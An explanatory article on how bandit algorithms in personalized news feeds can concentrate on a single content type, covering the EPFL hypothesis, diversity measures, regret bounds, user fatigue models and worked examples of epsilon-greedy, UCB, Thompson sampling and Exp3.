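# Extreme personalization in bandit-driven news feeds: why learned sampling distributions concentrate on a single type of content

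## How a personalized news feed learns what to show

A personalized news feed is a stream of articles, posts or videos that a website or app selects for each user. The software picks a handful of items out of thousands, starting with little information about what the user wants to read. It learns by showing items and recording clicks. Computer scientists often model this as a *multi-armed bandit* problem, named after the "one-armed bandit", an old name for a slot machine. In this problem, a gambler faces a row of slot machines with unknown payouts and learns about a machine only by playing it. A *bandit algorithm* repeatedly picks one option, records the reward for that option only, and adjusts its later picks.

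In 2017 and 2018, researchers at EPFL, the technical university in Lausanne, proposed that this way of learning explains why some feeds end up showing a user a single type of content. Their idea combines a mathematical claim with claims about real products and people.

### One round of the loop

Suppose a feed carries three types of article, and for one reader the algorithm currently picks sport with probability 0.7, politics with probability 0.2 and science with probability 0.1. These probabilities are the reader's *sampling distribution*. The reader opens the app, the algorithm picks a politics article, and the reader clicks on it. The reader had previously clicked on 4 of the 40 politics articles shown, so the count is now 5 of 41, and the estimated click rate for politics rises from 10% to about 12%. The algorithm shifts some probability towards politics and uses the updated distribution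 in the next round. This round gives no information about whether the reader would have clicked on sport or science, because neither was shown.

*A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) describes this loop for the front page of Yahoo. Each option, called an *arm*, is an article. Before each choice, the algorithm receives the *context*, a list of numbers that describe the user and the available articles. It then chooses an arm and collects a *reward* of 1 for a click or 0 for no click. The expected reward of an article is therefore its click rate, so an algorithm that maximizes reward maximizes clicks. Purchases or viewing time can also serve as the reward. On a log of more than 33 million events, the paper's algorithm got 12.5% more clicks than a standard bandit that ignored who the user was.

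An algorithm that always shows the item that looks best so far is *exploiting* its estimates, and it may never correct an early mistake. So it also has to *explore* by showing some items to learn about them, even if it loses a few clicks now. The simplest method, ε-greedy, shows a random item in a small fraction ε of the rounds and the best-looking item in the rest.

Researchers grade a bandit algorithm by its *regret*, the reward it loses compared with always showing the best option:

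regret after T rounds = T × (expected reward of the best arm) − (total reward collected)

When the system uses context, "best" means best for that user at that moment. If our reader's true click rates are 15% for sport and 10% for politics, the *gap* between the best type and the second-best is 5 percentage points. Showing a thousand politics articles instead of sport therefore yields 50 fewer expected clicks, and the formula includes no reward for variety to offset that loss.

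The example treated types as arms. If the arms are articles, someone must first sort them into types. A *content type* is a class of items, such as sport or left-leaning news, and its probability is the sum of the probabilities of its articles. A bandit can run without these classes, so they are often labels that a researcher adds. Celis and Vishnoi (2017) point out in *Fair Personalization* that online advertising may already have the features needed for this sorting, while news feeds may not.

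### The hypothesis and its links

Celis, Kapoor and colleagues (2018) describe the same loop in *An Algorithmic Framework to Control Bias in Bandit-based Personalization*. They observe that as an algorithm learns more about a user, the probability distributions "tend to become sparse", meaning that the probability gathers on a small subset of the entries. They hypothesize that this sparsity "is what leads to extreme personalization", in which feeds "skew entirely to a single type of content".

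The wording of this claim varies. In the 2017 workshop version, Celis and Vishnoi write that the distributions "become sparse", without "tend to", and they "propose" the link to extreme personalization. The claim is unqualified later in the 2018 paper, where the entire probability mass for each context "ends up on a single group" and this is described as the root cause of bias. Most of the paper is about a remedy, bandit algorithms with a minimum and maximum share for each type of content, which can be useful even if the diagnosis is wrong.

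To get from a bandit algorithm to an affected reader, four things have to be true:

1. The sampling distribution becomes sparse.
2. The sparsity falls on content types, and not only on single articles.
3. The feeds that companies actually run behave this way.
4. The narrowing does something to the people who use them.

What sparsity means also depends on the algorithm, even though it looks like the safest of these. Li and colleagues' method computes an optimistic estimate of every article's click rate and shows the article with the highest estimate. It therefore puts all the probability on one article in every round, including the first, when it has no data. For algorithms of this kind, a sparse distribution in a single round means very little, so one has to count how often each type of content appears over many rounds.

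A feed that concentrates on a few articles does not necessarily concentrate on one type of content. Celis and colleagues simulated two types with four articles each. The average rewards are 0.82, 0.64, 0.46 and 0.28 for the type that the user prefers, and each is 0.1 lower for the other type. An algorithm that may show the same article forever settles on the one with an average reward of 0.82, so the feed consists of one type. But few people want to read the same article twice. The four articles with the highest average rewards, 0.82, 0.72, 0.64 and 0.54, alternate between the preferred type and the other one. A feed spread evenly over those four never shows half of the pool, but it shows both types equally often.

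The choice of arms also affects whether a feed narrows to one type of content. *Calibrated Recommendations with Contextual Bandits* (Feijer, Abdollahpouri and colleagues, 2025) describes a bandit that Spotify deployed on its home page in March 2025. Each arm is a mixture of music and podcasts, so the user may go on getting both types even if the bandit settles on one arm for good. The bandit picks a target mixture for the user's current context, builds a page that balances this target against predicted relevance, and earns a reward of 1 if the user engages with anything on the page. It explores in 1.5% of cases. In a live test, the rate at which podcast recommendations led to a stream was 36.6% higher than under a system that copied each user's mix from the past 90 days. This is some evidence against a general rule that bandits drive out the smaller type, but it is limited because the paper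 reports engagement rather than the share of podcasts on the page, and because podcasts are not news.

The EPFL papers do not directly test the hypothesis on the feeds of the large news and social platforms. The 2018 experiments are simulations, some with invented rewards and some with rewards derived from the reading records of 21 people. Celis and colleagues leave a field test to future work. *Controlling Polarization in Personalization* (Celis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2019), a related conference paper, uses a curated set of liberal and conservative articles and MovieLens, a collection of film ratings. The closest thing to a running feed is the demonstration in *Balanced News Using Constrained Bandit-based Personalization* (Kapoor, Keswani and colleagues, 2018), a news search page with two types of article, liberal and conservative. A click on one type raises that type's share in the next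 iteration. If a user keeps clicking on liberal articles, the unconstrained version can drift until no conservative ones remain. The demonstration shows that this drift is possible under an update rule the researchers chose, but not whether Facebook or Google News drifts in the same way.

The hypothesis does not cover how the feed affects its readers. Kapoor and colleagues raise those effects as motivation, writing that personalization can lead to opinion bubbles and to mistrust of information that does not match a person's opinion. That claim needs separate evidence, because a reader could see only left-leaning articles for a year and keep the same opinions, or change their mind after one article in a very mixed feed.

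### Measuring concentration

To say that a feed has narrowed, one needs a number. Counting the types that appear is too crude, because a type with a 1% share counts as much as one with 90%. The share of the largest type is better, but it ignores how the rest divides. The usual choice is *entropy*, which uses all the shares p₁, p₂, … at once:

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

Entropy is 0 when the feed shows only one type and highest when all types have equal shares. Most people find its units hard to interpret, so it helps to take the exponential, e^H. This gives the *effective number of types*, which is how many equally common types would produce the same entropy. It is 1 for a single-type feed and k for an even split over k types. For the reader above, with shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the entropy is about 0.80 and the effective number is about 2.2, so the feed is slightly more varied than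 an even split between two types. If the shares moved to 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the effective number would drop to about 1.1, although all three types would still be present.

*PersonaAct* (2026), an audit of short-video platforms, ran simulated users on fresh accounts at the Chinese site Bilibili and tracked the entropy of the categories that the site recommended. It also used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ and is 0 when they are identical.

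The effective number depends on how finely the content is classified. With Kapoor and colleagues' two types, it cannot exceed 2. A feed that is half sport and half politics scores that maximum. If all the sport is football and all the politics is one election, the same feed would score 2 out of a possible 10 under a finer classification with five subtypes in each class. *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (2026) cites earlier work that found variety across coarse categories hiding convergence within them.

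A short feed also often shows fewer types of content than the distribution it is drawn from. Ten draws from our reader's distribution contain no science about 35% of the time (0.9 to the tenth power). An auditor who looked at one screen would often report two types of content when the algorithm is still serving three.

### Three patterns that look alike

Complaints about personalization tend to conflate three patterns. One user's feed can narrow, different users' feeds can grow apart, and the whole platform can shift towards one type of content. The table gives an example of each, with two readers who see the same number of items. Shares are percentages of politics and sport, before and after.

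| What happens | Reader A | Reader B | Whole platform | Effective number of types for each reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each feed narrows | 70/30 → 95/5 | 30/70 → 5/95 | 50/50 → 50/50 | 1.84 → 1.22 |
| The feeds grow apart | 70/30 → 70/30 | 70/30 → 30/70 | 70/30 → 50/50 | 1.84 → 1.84 |
| The platform tilts | 70/30 → 70/30 | 30/70 → 70/30 | 50/50 → 70/30 | 1.84 → 1.84 |

In the top row, both readers have lost most of their variety, but the platform totals look normal. In the middle row, the totals suggest a healthy change even though neither reader's feed is any more varied than before.

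When feeds narrow on average, they also grow apart, the platform tilts, or both. Either change can also happen without any feed narrowing. The platform's effective number of types equals the effective number within a typical feed (the geometric mean over readers) times a factor for how much the feeds differ, which is 1 when everyone gets the same mix. In the top row, the feeds narrow and the readers move apart, so the product goes from 1.84 × 1.09 to 1.22 × 1.64 and stays at 2. If both readers had ended at 95/5 in favour of politics, the platform would have tilted instead.

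In *Filter Bubble or Homogenization?*, Anwar, Schoenebeck and Dhillon (2024) argue that earlier research was incomplete because it did not keep such quantities separate. They place genres along a line and measure how widely one person's consumption ranges, on average, and how far apart different people's average genres lie. Earlier studies had found that recommendations weaken filter bubbles but make everyone's consumption more alike. In Anwar and colleagues' simulations, algorithms that recommend based on past consumption did weaken the filter bubble effect, which they define as the spread between users divided by the spread within users. But nearly all of the change came from users moving towards the same blockbusters, and each person's own range hardly changed. Recommendations can therefore "reduce filter bubbles" by this measure even when each person's consumption stays as narrow as before.

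The EPFL papers have a similar ambiguity. Their hypothesis is about one user's feed, but one of the main concerns in them is that different people see different things, for example that only minimum-wage job advertisements reach disadvantaged groups. Celis and Vishnoi score fairness by the largest difference between any two kinds of user in the probability of being shown a given type of content. A platform that showed everyone only sport would get a perfect score, although the limits they also place on each user's distribution can rule out such a platform.

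### Filter bubble and echo chamber

Many writers use "filter bubble" and "echo chamber" interchangeably for narrow feeds, but the terms refer to different things. Eli Pariser, an internet activist, coined "filter bubble" around 2010 for what happens when personalization selects what a person sees. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein used "echo chamber" for a situation in which people mostly encounter political opinions like their own and become more convinced of their own.

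Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, separated them in a way that researchers still follow. A filter bubble is just the fact that the system selects limited content. An echo chamber is a change in the user: repeated exposure to an item or a category strengthens, or weakens, the person's interest in it. Their model accordingly has two moving parts, the system's estimate of the user and the user's actual interest, and each can move the other. To study the echo chamber alone, they imagine a system that always serves the same item, so that it makes no choices, and ask what happens to the interest. (Under fairly mild conditions, they prove, it runs off to an extreme.)

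Celis and colleagues assume that rewards come from a fixed distribution, so in their model a reader's taste never changes, however many sport articles the feed serves. The model can produce a filter bubble in Jiang and colleagues' sense, but not an echo chamber. Explaining a *preference shift*, in which the feed makes people like sport more, would require adding something to the model.

Usage still varies. Jiang and colleagues' definition of a filter bubble can apply to a single user, while Anwar and colleagues' ratio requires at least two. Jiang and colleagues also extend Sunstein's term from political belief to interest in general, though a reader's interests can change without their beliefs changing. Growing interest in political articles is a preference shift, for example, but the reader's political opinions may stay the same.

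In practice, interest is hard to study because it can't be observed directly. If our reader clicks on more and more sport over a month, the reader may have come to like sport more, or the algorithm may have become better at finding sport articles that suit an unchanged taste. We can't tell which from click records alone. Jiang and colleagues list this as a main limitation of their work, because studying the effect reliably outside a simulation requires a good separate measure of the user's interests.

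## Why maximizing clicks favors a single type of content

A system that maximizes clicks would narrow the feed immediately if it had complete information about every reader's tastes from the first day. Narrowing therefore does not require a flaw in the learning process, such as overrating an early run of clicks.

This example has two readers and two types of content, A and B. User S has a strong preference and clicks on 10% of type A articles and 2% of type B articles. User W has a weak preference and clicks on 5% and 4%. We assume for now that these click rates never change.

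### The corner argument

Suppose the feed draws type *a* with probability p_a, and the reader clicks on that type at rate μ_a. The expected number of clicks per *impression* (one showing of one item) is

expected reward = p₁μ₁ + p₂μ₂ + … + p_kμ_k

This is a weighted average of the click rates. A weighted average can't exceed the largest number in it, and it reaches that number only if all the weight is on the type with the highest click rate. For user W, moving one percentage point of probability from B to A gains one click per 10,000 impressions. The gain is the same whether A's share is 10% or 98%, so maximizing clicks means moving all of B's probability to A.

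Mathematicians would say that the maximum lies at a corner. The possible distributions over three types form a triangle whose corners are the three single-type feeds, and a linear function on a triangle is highest at a corner. If two types tie exactly, every mix of the two is equally good, but a lead of any size breaks the tie. (Limits on each type's share cut off these corners, and the maximum moves to a corner of the shape that remains.)

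A system that maximizes clicks shows only A to both user S and user W, even though A's lead in click rate is smaller for W. The size of the lead only affects how many clicks an even split would lose. Over 1,000 impressions, an all-A feed earns 100 clicks from S, while an even split earns 60. For W, the figures are 50 and 45.

If the system uses context, such as the time of day, the argument applies to each context separately. A reader who prefers sport in the morning and politics in the evening would get only sport and then only politics, so the day's feed would still contain both.

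### Showing types in proportion to taste

Many people would expect a personalized feed to mirror their tastes instead. The Netflix researcher Harald Steck coined the term "calibrated recommendations" for this in 2018, as the survey *Calibrated Recommendations* (2025) recounts. In his example, someone who has watched 70 romance films and 30 action films should get a list that is about 70% romance and 30% action.

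Maximization would instead fill the list with romance films. Suppose each romance film has a 70% chance of being what the viewer wants, and each action film a 30% chance. Ten romance films then yield 7 hits on average, while seven romance and three action films yield 0.7 × 7 + 0.3 × 3 = 5.8. *Ordered Submodularity and its Applications to Diversifying Recommendations* (2022) describes the risk as "crowding out" a user's minor interests. Similarly, if the feed showed types in proportion to their click rates, user S would click about 87 times per 1,000 impressions instead of 100, and user W about 46 times instead of 50.

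A small change to the objective makes the best list a mix of genres again. *Reconciling the accuracy-diversity trade-off in recommendations* (2023) analyzes a version of Steck's example in which the viewer is in the mood for only one of the two genres. Films of the other genre are worth nothing, and the values of films of the right genre are drawn from an exponential distribution. If the objective is the total value of the list, the best list is all romance. But if the viewer will watch only one film, the objective is the value of the best film on the list, and each extra film of the same genre adds less. On average, the second romance film adds half as much as the first, and the third adds a third as much as the first.

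In a list of ten, the seventh romance film is then worth 0.7/7 = 0.1 and the third action film is worth 0.3/3 = 0.1, while an eighth romance film would add only 0.0875. So the best list has seven romance films and three action films, which is Steck's proportion. A feed that maximizes total clicks corresponds to the first version, because every click counts in full no matter how many came before it.

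### How often a learning system must show the weaker type

A real system has to explore, so it can't exclude type B from the start. With two types, regret is the gap multiplied by the number of times the system shows B, so low regret means showing B rarely.

In 1985 the statisticians Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins found a lower limit. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012), in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*, give the version for rewards of 0 or 1, such as clicks. It covers algorithms that do well on every instance, meaning that for any set of click rates, the number of times they show an inferior type grows more slowly than any power of T, the number of rounds. This condition excludes an algorithm that always shows A, which would be perfect for user S but terrible for someone who prefers B. It also excludes ε-greedy with a fixed ε, which never stops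 showing B at random. For algorithms that qualify, when T is large,

number of times the algorithm shows B ≥ about ln T / KL(μ_B, μ_A)

KL is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which measures how quickly data from one distribution rule out another. Here it is the average evidence that one impression of B provides against the possibility that B is as good as A. For click rates p and q,

KL(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

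For user S, p is 0.02 and q is 0.10. S is 0.98/0.90 ≈ 1.09 times as likely to ignore a type B article under the true click rate of 2% as under a rate of 10%, and five times as likely to click one under 10% as under 2%. Ignored articles are far more common than clicks, so the log-likelihood ratio averages about 0.051 per impression in favor of the true rate.

The proof that Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi present compares S with a lookalike, a hypothetical reader who behaves the same way except for clicking on slightly more than 10% of type B articles. A good algorithm has to show the lookalike mostly B. It can tell the two readers apart only by showing them B, since they respond to A in the same way. If it mistakes the lookalike for S, it shows the wrong type for nearly all of the T rounds, so the probability of this mistake must be no more than about 1/T. Reducing the probability that far takes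 about ln T units of evidence, and each impression of B provides KL units on average, so dividing ln T by KL gives the bound.

| | User S | User W |
|---|---|---|
| Click rates for A and B | 10% and 2% | 5% and 4% |
| KL(μ_B, μ_A) | 0.0513 | 0.00113 |
| Bound on B in 10,000 impressions | 180 (1.8%) | 8,200 (82%) |
| Bound on B in 1,000,000 impressions | 270 (0.03%) | 12,300 (1.2%) |

The number of type B articles keeps growing, but so slowly that their share tends to zero. A lower bound alone doesn't show that any algorithm gets this close to a single-type feed, but Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi describe one, KL-UCB, whose regret can come arbitrarily close to the bound in the long run. *Regret Tail Characterization of Optimal Bandit Algorithms with Generic Rewards* (2026) showed that for optimal algorithms, the number of times they pick an inferior arm, divided by ln T, converges to 1/KL. For these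 algorithms, the bound also gives how often B appears in the long run.

For user S, showing B 180 times loses about 14 of a possible 1,000 clicks. So under these assumptions, the hypothesis is right that the feed narrows as the algorithm learns. But the single-type feed is the goal from the start, and the algorithm keeps some B in the feed in order to learn.

The 82% for user W can't be a real minimum, because a system that chose at random would show B only half the time. The bound is asymptotic, so it describes the limit of very large T and can be far off before then. Garivier, Ménard and Stoltz (2016) simulated a six-armed bandit in *Explore First, Exploit Next*, whose best two arms had reward rates of 0.05 and 0.04, the same as W's. The regret of Thompson sampling, a standard algorithm, stayed below the lower bound unless T was extremely large. They distinguish an initial phase in which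 the algorithm draws all arms about equally often, a transition in which differences become visible, and a final logarithmic phase that "may often be out of reach in applications".

They also prove a bound that holds from the first round for any algorithm that shows the best arm at least as often as random choice would. With two types, such an algorithm must give B at least a quarter of the impressions, on average, as long as T is at most 1/(8 KL). This guarantee covers the first 110 impressions for user W, but only the first two for user S.

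At 50 articles a day, 10,000 impressions take 200 days. If the system learned about each reader only from that reader's own clicks, user S could have a nearly single-type feed within a year. A million impressions would take almost 55 years, so the figure for user W has little practical meaning.

### When readers get tired of a type

So far the click rates have been fixed. But someone who has just read nine articles about football may be less keen on a tenth. Suppose a reader's click rate for type A falls as A's share p of the feed grows, from 10% when A is rare to 2% when A fills the feed, while the rate for B stays at 4%. The expected reward per impression is then

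p(0.10 − 0.08p) + 0.04(1 − p) = 0.04 + 0.06p − 0.08p²

This curve peaks at p = 0.06/0.16 = 37.5%. At that share, the reader clicks on 7% of type A articles and about 5.1% of all articles. The overall click rate would be 2% in an all-A feed and 4% in an all-B feed. The best feed is therefore mostly B, even though the reader likes A more at the start, because each additional A article lowers the click rate on the other A articles.

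A system that ignores this effect still doesn't end up with a single type. If it keeps shifting towards whichever type currently has the higher click rate, it stops at 75% A, where both types have a click rate of 4%. At that mix, it gets no more clicks than if it had never shown A.

Mild boredom is not enough to make a mix best, though. If the click rate for A fell only from 10% to 7% as A's share of the feed rose to 100%, an all-A feed would still get the most clicks. If the rate falls linearly as A's share grows and B's rate is unaffected, a mix gets more clicks only when the total fall is more than half of A's initial lead over B. A weaker preference for A therefore takes less boredom to offset. User S's click rate for A would have to fall from 10% to below 6%, but user W's only from 5% to below 4.5%.

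Researchers have built several bandit models around this idea. In *Rotting Bandits* (2017), an arm's expected reward falls with the number of times the algorithm has picked it and never recovers. *Rotting bandits are not harder than stochastic ones* (2018) notes that if the rates of decay are known, the best policy is to pick the arm with the highest current expected reward. For a feed, that would mean showing A until its click rate has dropped to B's level and mixing the two from then on. *Fatigue-Aware Bandits for Dependent Click Models* (Cao, Sun and colleagues, 2020) also considers boredom from seeing too many similar recommendations.

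In many cases interest recovers after a break. Leqi, Kılınç-Karzan and colleagues (2020), in *Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects*, give each arm a satiation level that rises whenever the algorithm picks the arm and fades otherwise:

next satiation level = γ × (current level + 1 if the algorithm picks the arm now)

expected reward = base reward − λ × current level

With a base click rate of 10%, γ = 0.5 and λ = 0.08, successive type A articles would get click rates of 10%, 6%, 4% and 3%, approaching 2%. If the feed draws A at random with probability p, the average click rate for A is 0.10 − 0.08p, as in the example above. A system can get more clicks by spacing the A articles evenly. Strictly alternating A and B would get clicks on about 5.7% of articles, compared with 5.1% for the best random mix. Leqi and colleagues prove that if all arms have identical parameters, the best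 policy is to cycle through them. When the arms differ, always choosing the currently best arm is not always optimal, because letting that arm rest longer can increase total clicks.

A model in which past recommendations affect later rewards doesn't necessarily favor variety. Hwang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Block Optimism for Nonstationary Bandits with Latent Linear Dynamics*, study a model where showing one item can change a user's response to many related items. A learner in this model should be compared with the best sequence of recommendations, which they approximate by repeating a well-chosen block. They contrast this with an earlier model in which the effects of past and present recommendations add up, and the standard of comparison is again to repeat one action.

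The single-type result requires only that each showing contribute a fixed number of expected clicks, now and later, regardless of what else the feed shows. Fixed click rates, which Celis and colleagues assume, guarantee this but aren't strictly necessary.

Film ratings in MovieLens offer some evidence on how well the assumption holds for real people. In *Fighting Boredom in Recommender Systems with Linear Reinforcement Learning*, Warlop, Lazaric and Mary (2018) found that average ratings for comedy, action and thrillers fell steadily as the number of films of the same genre a user had recently rated increased. Ratings for drama rose at first and fell only after a user had rated many dramas. These data are observational, and the timestamps show when people submitted a rating, which may be long after they watched the film.

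Warlop and colleagues also used 15 days of advertising data from Criteo, where the same users had seen the output of two recommendation systems at different frequencies. In a simulator built from these data, always using the better system got 46% more clicks than always using the worse one. Switching to whichever system was better at the moment got 61% more, and the best planned alternation got 95% more. The effect is large, but it was simulated, and the two options were recommendation systems rather than types of content.

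*Learning User Boredom Constraints in Sequential Recommender Systems* (Zvi and Kaminka, 2026) studies boredom with single items. Zvi and Kaminka worked with the maker of ElliQ, a home robot that suggests activities to older people. They ran a bandit with 34 users and limited how soon the robot could repeat a suggestion. Acceptance rose from 61% after two weeks to 68.9% after eight. The company's previous method, which also had such limits, achieved 64.7%, so the trial doesn't show how much the limits contributed. It also doesn't show whether people tire of a whole type of content, since someone bored with one song may still want music.

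The most direct test is an experiment in *A Field Test of Bandit Algorithms for Recommendations* (Leqi, Zhou and colleagues, 2023). Crowdworkers read 50 comics from five series, including one of conservative and one of liberal political cartoons, and rated each comic from 1 to 9. One group of 40 cycled through the series, while 38 others read ten comics from one series before starting the next. Ratings were significantly higher under cycling for three of the five series, with the largest differences for the conservative (0.45 points) and liberal (0.57 points) cartoons. If preferences were fixed, the groups' average ratings should have matched, because both groups read the same comics.

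These averages combine opposite reactions. People who didn't read comics daily preferred the cycling order for every series, by as much as 1.5 points, while daily readers preferred repetition by 0.4 to 0.7 points. The subgroups had only 16 to 23 people each, and the study measured enjoyment over half an hour rather than clicks over months. But if some readers like a type more as they see more of it, the case for a single-type feed is stronger for them.

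Ordinary bandit algorithms also chose the comics for other participants. UCB, which assumes fixed preferences, earned an average total rating of 324 out of 450, compared with 317 for cycling. The totals varied so much between people that this difference means little, but they show no sign that ignoring boredom made the comics less enjoyable overall.

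## How each update rule shifts the distribution

User S's click rates are again fixed at 10% for type A and 2% for type B. To learn these rates, a system needs an *update rule*, the formula that uses each click or ignored article to set the probabilities for the next round. The rule determines how fast B's share falls and whether B keeps any share in the long run. In the examples, the arms are the two types and the system learns only from S's own behavior.

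### Epsilon-greedy

ε-greedy estimates each type's click rate as clicks divided by impressions, and it picks a type at random in a fraction ε of the rounds. Half of the random picks land on the leading type, so with ε = 0.1 the leader gets 95% of the feed and the other type gets 5%.

Suppose S has seen 50 articles of each type and clicked on five from A and one from B. The estimates are 10% and 2%, and the feed is 95% A. S then sees another B article and clicks on it. B's estimate rises to 2/51, or 3.9%, but the feed stays at 95% A because A still leads. The split between A and B can only be 95/5 or 5/95, and it changes only when the estimates cross. After enough data they stop crossing, and B stays at 5%. The effective number of types is 1.22, and showing B articles loses 0.05 × 0.08 × 1,000 = 4 clicks per 1,000 impressions compared with showing only A.

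To avoid this permanent cost, a designer can let ε fall over time. Celis and colleagues use the schedule

ε in round t = min(1, 4/(r d² t))

Here d is the gap (or ½ if the gap is larger), and r depends on how much the limits on each type's share let it vary. With two types and no limits, r is ½. For S, the algorithm would pick at random for the first 1,250 impressions and then use ε = 1,250/t, so B's chance of appearing would be 625/t.

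B's share then tends to zero, but the number of B articles shown keeps growing because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without bound, roughly like ln t. S would see about 1,900 of them in the first 10,000 impressions and 4,800 in the first million. If ε fell much faster, say as 1/t², the total number of random picks would be finite and an early mistake could be permanent. The schedule also depends on the gap, which the operators of a real system don't know in advance.

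### UCB

UCB stands for "upper confidence bound". The algorithm that Li and colleagues tested on Yahoo's front page belongs to this family. Kalvit and Zeevi (2021), in *A Closer Look at the Worst-case Behavior of Multi-armed Bandit Algorithms*, describe a simple version that gives each type an index:

index = estimated click rate + √(ρ ln t / N)

N is the number of times the algorithm has shown the type, and ρ sets how much the algorithm explores. The standard version, UCB1, has ρ = 2. The square root is a bonus for uncertainty, and the algorithm always shows the type with the highest index.

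UCB makes no random draw, so its "distribution" is the share of impressions that each type gets over time.

Suppose S has seen 713 articles of type A and 287 of type B, and the estimates match the true click rates. The bonus is 0.139 for A and 0.219 for B, so both indices are about 0.239. If the algorithm shows B and S ignores the article, B's bonus shrinks and A has the higher index. While the algorithm shows A, A's bonus shrinks, and B's grows because ln t rises while B's N stays the same. Eventually B has the higher index again, and the algorithm shows another B article.

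These returns become rarer because ln t grows more and more slowly. It rises by the same amount between impressions 1,000 and 10,000 as between 10,000 and 100,000. In the long run A's bonus is negligible, and B returns only when its own bonus reaches the gap. Setting √(2 ln t / N) equal to the gap gives

number of times UCB1 shows B ≈ 2 ln t / gap²

which is the limit that *The Sliding Regret in Stochastic Bandits* (2023) proves. For S, it means that the total number of impressions eventually has to grow by about 0.3% between one B article and the next. The wait gets longer in proportion to the length of the feed's history.

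This takes a long time for S. If we ignore chance and solve for the point where the two indices are equal, B gets 29% of the first 1,000 impressions, 12% of the first 10,000 and 0.4% of the first million. The Lai–Robbins bound for 10,000 impressions was only 180 B articles, or 1.8%.

Kalvit and Zeevi also prove that the shares under UCB are "asymptotically deterministic". Two readers with S's tastes would therefore end up with almost the same mix of A and B, even if one happened to click more in the first week.

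### Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling keeps a range of plausible click rates for each type instead of a single estimate. For clicks, this is usually a *Beta distribution*, a curve over the numbers from 0 to 1 that gets narrower as data accumulate:

plausible click rates for a type: Beta(1 + clicks, 1 + ignored articles)

In each round, the algorithm draws one click rate at random from each type's curve and shows an article of the type with the higher draw. A click adds 1 to that type's first number, and an ignored article adds 1 to its second.

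Both types start at Beta(1, 1), where every click rate is equally plausible, so each has a 50% chance of having the higher draw. After 50 impressions of each type, with five clicks on A and one on B, the curves are Beta(6, 46) and Beta(2, 50), and B has the higher draw 5.6% of the time. One more article from B lowers that chance to 5.3% if S ignores it, or raises it to 12.8% if S clicks on it.

Doubling the data to 100 impressions of each type, with ten clicks on A and two on B, leaves the observed click rates unchanged but lowers B's chance to 0.9%. The curve for B has narrowed around 2%, so a draw high enough to beat A is much less likely.

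*The Typical Behavior of Bandit Algorithms* (Fan and Glynn, 2022) analyzes rewards that follow a normal distribution with a variance of 1. It approximates the chance of showing the inferior option after it has been shown j times as exp(−j × gap²/2). Each showing lowers that chance by the same factor, so the waits between showings grow exponentially.

For clicks, the Kullback–Leibler divergence in the Lai–Robbins bound replaces gap²/2. It is 0.051 for S, so once the algorithm has an accurate estimate of A's click rate, each B article shown lowers B's chance of being shown again by about 5% on average. *The Sliding Regret* shows that this chance falls roughly as 1/t over time. By a rough calculation, S would see 100 to 200 B articles in the first 10,000 impressions.

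Thompson sampling narrows S's feed far sooner than UCB1 because its Beta distributions account for the low variance of S's clicks, not because it draws at random. When Fan and Glynn designed both algorithms for the same normal rewards, both showed the inferior option about 2 ln T / gap² times in the long run. UCB1's bonus is the right size for rewards with a variance of 1, but S's clicks have a variance of only 0.09 for A and 0.02 for B. KL-UCB, which is also designed for clicks, makes a correction similar to Thompson sampling's.

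Fan and Glynn also found that in the long run, the number of times the algorithm shows an inferior option varies only because that option's rewards vary. If two readers with S's tastes saw different numbers of B articles, it would mostly be because one reader happened to click on more of those articles.

### Exponential weights

The algorithm known as Exp3 was built for rewards that may change in any way over time, but it also works when click rates are fixed. It gives each type a score, the estimated total reward so far, and turns the scores into probabilities:

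probability of a type = exp(η × its score) ÷ the sum of exp(η × score) over all types

The *learning rate* η controls how strongly the algorithm reacts to each observation.

The scores can't simply count clicks, because a type that the algorithm shows often would collect clicks just by being there. Exp3 therefore divides each reward by the probability with which it showed the article:

addition to the score = reward ÷ probability for the type shown, and 0 for all others

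An *importance-weighted* estimate divides the clicks on each type of article by the probability of showing that type. Suppose the algorithm shows reader S 1,000 articles, picking type A with probability 0.9 and type B with probability 0.1. S clicks on about 90 of the 900 type A articles and 2 of the 100 type B articles. Dividing by the probabilities gives scores of 100 and 20, which estimate the clicks each type would have earned if it had filled all 1,000 slots. The estimate is right on average, whatever the probabilities are.

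The *log-odds* of A over B, ln(p_A/p_B), therefore grow on average by η times the gap per impression. With η = 0.05 and a gap of 0.08, the average increase is 0.004. Starting from an even split, the log-odds would reach 2 after 500 impressions (88% A) and 4 after 1,000 (98% A). Because the log-odds grow steadily, B's share shrinks exponentially, faster than under any of the other rules.

But a single click can shift the distribution far more than the average update does. At the start, when both types have a probability of 0.5, a click on A adds 0.05/0.5 = 0.1 to A's log-odds and raises its share from 50% to 52.5%. At 98% A, a click on B adds 0.05/0.018 = 2.8 to B's log-odds and raises its share from 1.8% to 23%. If B's share had already fallen to 0.25%, a single click would give it nearly the whole feed.

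One way to prevent this is a uniform floor. *Collaborative Spatial Reuse in Wireless Networks via Selfish Multi-Armed Bandits* (2017) gives the usual form, for K options:

probability of a type = (1 − γ) × (its exponential share) + γ/K

With γ = 0.1 and two types, B's probability is always at least 5%, as it is under ε-greedy with ε = 0.1. A click on B can then change the log-odds of the exponential shares by at most 0.05/0.05 = 1. A's probability would be about 84% after 500 impressions and 93% after 1,000, and would settle near 95%.

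The floor is optional, though. The textbook *Online Learning* (2019) shows that Exp3 works without it if the algorithm counts losses instead of rewards. An ignored article is then a loss of 1 and a click is a loss of 0. *Fast EXP3 Algorithms* (2025) writes the update for the option that the algorithm has just shown as

new weight = old weight × exp(−η × loss ÷ probability)

and leaves the other weights alone. Each option's probability is its share of the total weight.

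On average the log-odds still grow by 0.004 per impression, but B's share now rises slowly and falls sharply. When B is at 1.8%, an ignored A article raises it to 1.9%, and an ignored B article cuts it to 0.1%. S ignores nine out of ten A articles, so B's share gradually recovers between showings of B. It can't jump as it does in the reward version. *Nonstochastic Bandits with Composite Anonymous Feedback* (2021) proves that the increases in probability from one update add up to at most η, which is 5 percentage points here.

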